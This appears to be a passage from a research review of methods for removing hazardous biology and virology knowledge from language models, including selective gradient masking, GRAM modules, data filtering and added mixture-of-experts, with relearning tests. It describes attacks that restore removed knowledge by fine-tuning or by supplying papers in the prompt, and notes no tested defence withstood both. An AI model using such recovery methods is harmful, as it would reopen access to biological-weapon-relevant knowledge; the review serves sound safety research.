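Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. Their team included Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and Panickssery, who had criticised the 2024 relearning test.

The 2024 masks let output weights learn from forget text. They also stop gradients from passing back through masked neurons, which distorts the gradients that earlier layers receive. Selective gradient masking avoids both problems by calculating the full gradient for every parameter, then setting the gradients outside the target part to zero just before the optimiser's update. The target part learns from a correct gradient, and text with a forget label changes nothing else. The target part includes attention heads as well as MLP neurons, and the masks cover every layer.

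Shilov and colleagues also switched the target part off whenever the model trained on text they were confident was harmless. This trained the model to work without the part they would later remove. The 2024 virology model was not trained this way.

In the main test, the researchers removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled as biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. The target part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without those or the articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment (strict filtering).

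They tried the older kind of mask on the same task, and it made training much less efficient. After full training, that model's losses on biology and on other text were about the same as the weakly filtered model's after 20% of its training. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the older method had needed careful tuning and here it used the same number of heads and neurons as the new one. The virology experiment also routed far less text, so routing probably did less harm there. But the result makes it harder to assume that routing did the 2024 model no harm during training.

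Selective gradient masking had a much smaller penalty. An ordinary model could have matched the masked model's loss on general knowledge with about 5% less computing (Shilov and colleagues also give the figure as 6%). The penalty was 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, compared with 7% for weak filtering and 67% for strict filtering. Removing biology therefore did considerable damage to neighbouring subjects, which the virology experiment could not have detected.

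### Relearning biology from millions of tokens

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

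The whole Wikipedia collection contained about 137 million biology tokens, and the routed model needed about two-thirds as many to catch up. That is much closer to relearning the subject than to uncovering hidden knowledge. The quick recovery after RMU also shows that the test can detect shallow removal, which nobody had checked for the two-sample test of 2024.

A model that is slightly worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when their loss on general knowledge was about as high as the routed model's. The routed model now took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which the researchers interpret to mean that some of the knowledge had been only superficially erased. On this evidence, routing was about as durable as leaving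 out the biology articles.

Two further measurements address doubts about the 2024 losses. Before comparing models, Shilov and colleagues adjusted how readily each model predicted each token in its vocabulary. This should correct much of the inflated loss that a "tug of war" between neurons would cause, because the adjustment can cancel a constant downward push on a word. They also examined the losses on individual tokens and found a moderate rise across much of the biology text rather than a few extreme values.

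### Where unlabelled text goes

Absorption was only a hypothesis in 2024. Shilov and colleagues tested it on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. After training, they gave the model new stories without masks and measured how strongly each story would change each part of the network, relative to the size of that part's parameters.

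Spanish stories mainly changed the target part, and English stories mainly changed the rest of the network, as expected if absorption occurs. But the updates to the rest of the network were only slightly larger from English than from Spanish, so their size alone doesn't show that it was learning little Spanish.

Better evidence comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid the labels on 20% of the Spanish training text, about 144 million tokens, and deleted the target part after training. The model then predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

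Spanish is an easier case than virology, though, because many Spanish words never appear in English stories, while virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology.

### Virology in a removable module

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, came closest to the 2024 experiment, because virology was one of the subjects they removed. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject beside the main MLP in every layer. The output of the layer is

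$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a batch of virology text, the virology module is on and always learns. In the main experiment, the rest of the network learned from only half of these batches, chosen at random. On general text, the main network always learns, and a random module is also switched on for one batch in five so that the model learns to work with or without it. Removing virology afterwards only requires switching off its module.

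Letting the shared network learn from some virology text improves the model when the module is on, but leaves more virology knowledge in it when the module is off.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. Let $L_D(s)$ be the loss of an ordinary model on subject $D$ after $s$ training steps. For an altered model with loss $\ell$, and an ordinary model with final loss $\ell_0$,

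$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L_D^{-1}(\ell)}{L_D^{-1}(\ell_0)}.$$

If the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and the altered model's virology loss equals the ordinary model's virology loss at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 on a removed subject means the removal achieved nothing. Even a perfectly filtered model scores well above 0, because it learns most of the language used in virology papers from general text.

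The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so a higher virology loss is less likely to reflect only unfamiliarity with that format. But those papers came from arXiv, which hosts mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, so a higher loss could still reflect poorer prediction of biomedical writing in general.

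With its module on, the model had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. As the researchers gradually turned the module down to zero, performance on virology fell while performance on general text stayed almost the same, so deletion harmed general performance much less than in 2024.

In the relearning test, each model trained on 512 sequences from a removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. Averaged over the removed subjects, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, a form of post-hoc unlearning that makes a model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible, lost most of its effect. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, relearning raised the ratio from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt. Roland and colleagues say the test models a limited attacker, and they expect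 more training to restore some of the knowledge, even in filtered models.

In the main setting, another method did about as well as GRAM. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and taught it each sensitive subject through small added matrices (LoRA). Removing the matrices restores the filtered model. GRAM worked better when several subjects were switched on together.

Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict when they switched off the virology module. In a sentence about dormant herpes infection, the loss rose mainly on terms such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", and hardly changed on grammatical words. This is closer to losing specialist knowledge than to getting slightly worse at everything. They chose the sentence to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

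### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, using more training data for larger models. Larger models had lower compute ratios on removed subjects, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result by Rathi and Radford for filtering alone, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

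But these runs kept virology and removed the other three subjects, so they are not evidence that virology removal improves with size. The two largest sizes also had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, the researchers changed how they combined gradients, which raised GRAM's score on the retained virology text above the trend.

The larger models also seemed to resist relearning better, though the test's design explains at least part of this. The 512 sequences amounted to about 22% of the text on each subject for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker trying to restore a large model's knowledge would presumably collect more text.

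The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more for misuse, so a falling ratio doesn't mean the larger model is safer. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, had not applied the method to its production models when the summary appeared in July 2026. Nobody yet knows whether the separation lasts through the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

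### Filtering when the labels are wrong

The largest relearning test on hazardous biology used filtering instead of routing. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing about 8% of the documents with their stronger filter. They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-bio forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The 2024 test had taken two samples from the same set.

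The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-hoc safeguards, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They caution that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of training for a capable attacker. Good data may be harder to obtain, since even WMDP, which is only a proxy, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering may not be the upper limit on resistance to relearning either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and periodically made it worse at predicting medical text on purpose. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the 1-billion-parameter version needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

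The main argument for routing over filtering is that it handles labelling mistakes better. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that when a filter misses hazardous text, the filtered model has to store the facts from that text in its general parameters, while a routed model can rely on the part that already holds such facts.

Roland and colleagues tested this by hiding half the labels when training models of 400 million parameters. Text without a label could update every module. After deletion, GRAM had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This advantage is much larger than the one routing had in the 2024 children's stories experiment. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

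Few developers would accept a filter that misses half of the hazardous text, but routing can also help with rarer mistakes. In the bilingual experiment by Shilov and colleagues, their method had a better tradeoff than filtering even when only 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. However, its loss on English was higher than the filtered model's, and equal to what that model had reached after about 80% of its training.

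A commenter on the essay argued that leading developers would probably choose between the methods based on performance, where filtering has the advantage. Filtering also frees compute to train on other text. In the Wikipedia experiment, both filtered models predicted general topics better than the ordinary model did, while the routed model predicted them slightly worse. However, a developer who wants to offer several versions with different knowledge needs only one training run with GRAM, but a separate run for each version with filtering.

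The type of mistake also matters. The experiments with hidden labels removed them at random, so the unlabelled examples closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, and these may be the least likely to activate the target part of the network. In the Wikipedia experiment, where the mistakes came from a real classifier, routing needed only slightly more relearning than weak filtering and no more than strict filtering. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless text, a model trained with routing still loses what it learned from that text when the target part is deleted.

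### Models that have already been trained

Cloud and colleagues also tried several ways of fine-tuning existing models with Expand, Route, Ablate to make them unlearn knowledge, but none worked. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reports that routing during fine-tuning succeeded, but for behaviour the model was learning at the time, not for knowledge it already had.

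In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move existing knowledge in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers added eight experts to every layer, trained them on hazardous text while training the original experts on general text, and then removed the new experts.

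Removing the added experts from Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, lowered its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, so much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the rest of the model. A further round of RMU lowered accuracy to 32.4%, not far above guessing. The same RMU treatment without the added experts lowered it to 41.6%, so moving the knowledge helped, but RMU accounted for much of the drop.

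After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, accuracy rose only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the best separately tuned unlearning method. However, Jin and colleagues got this result by putting the hazardous experts back during fine-tuning and removing them again afterwards. When they fine-tuned the model without those experts, accuracy rose to 63.0%. Someone who downloads the public version would also have to fine-tune it without them. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so an attacker using hazardous text might recover more.

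### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even complete removal doesn't stop a model from using information a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP-bio forget set. Their filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness.

O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's activations when it processes hazardous material. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.
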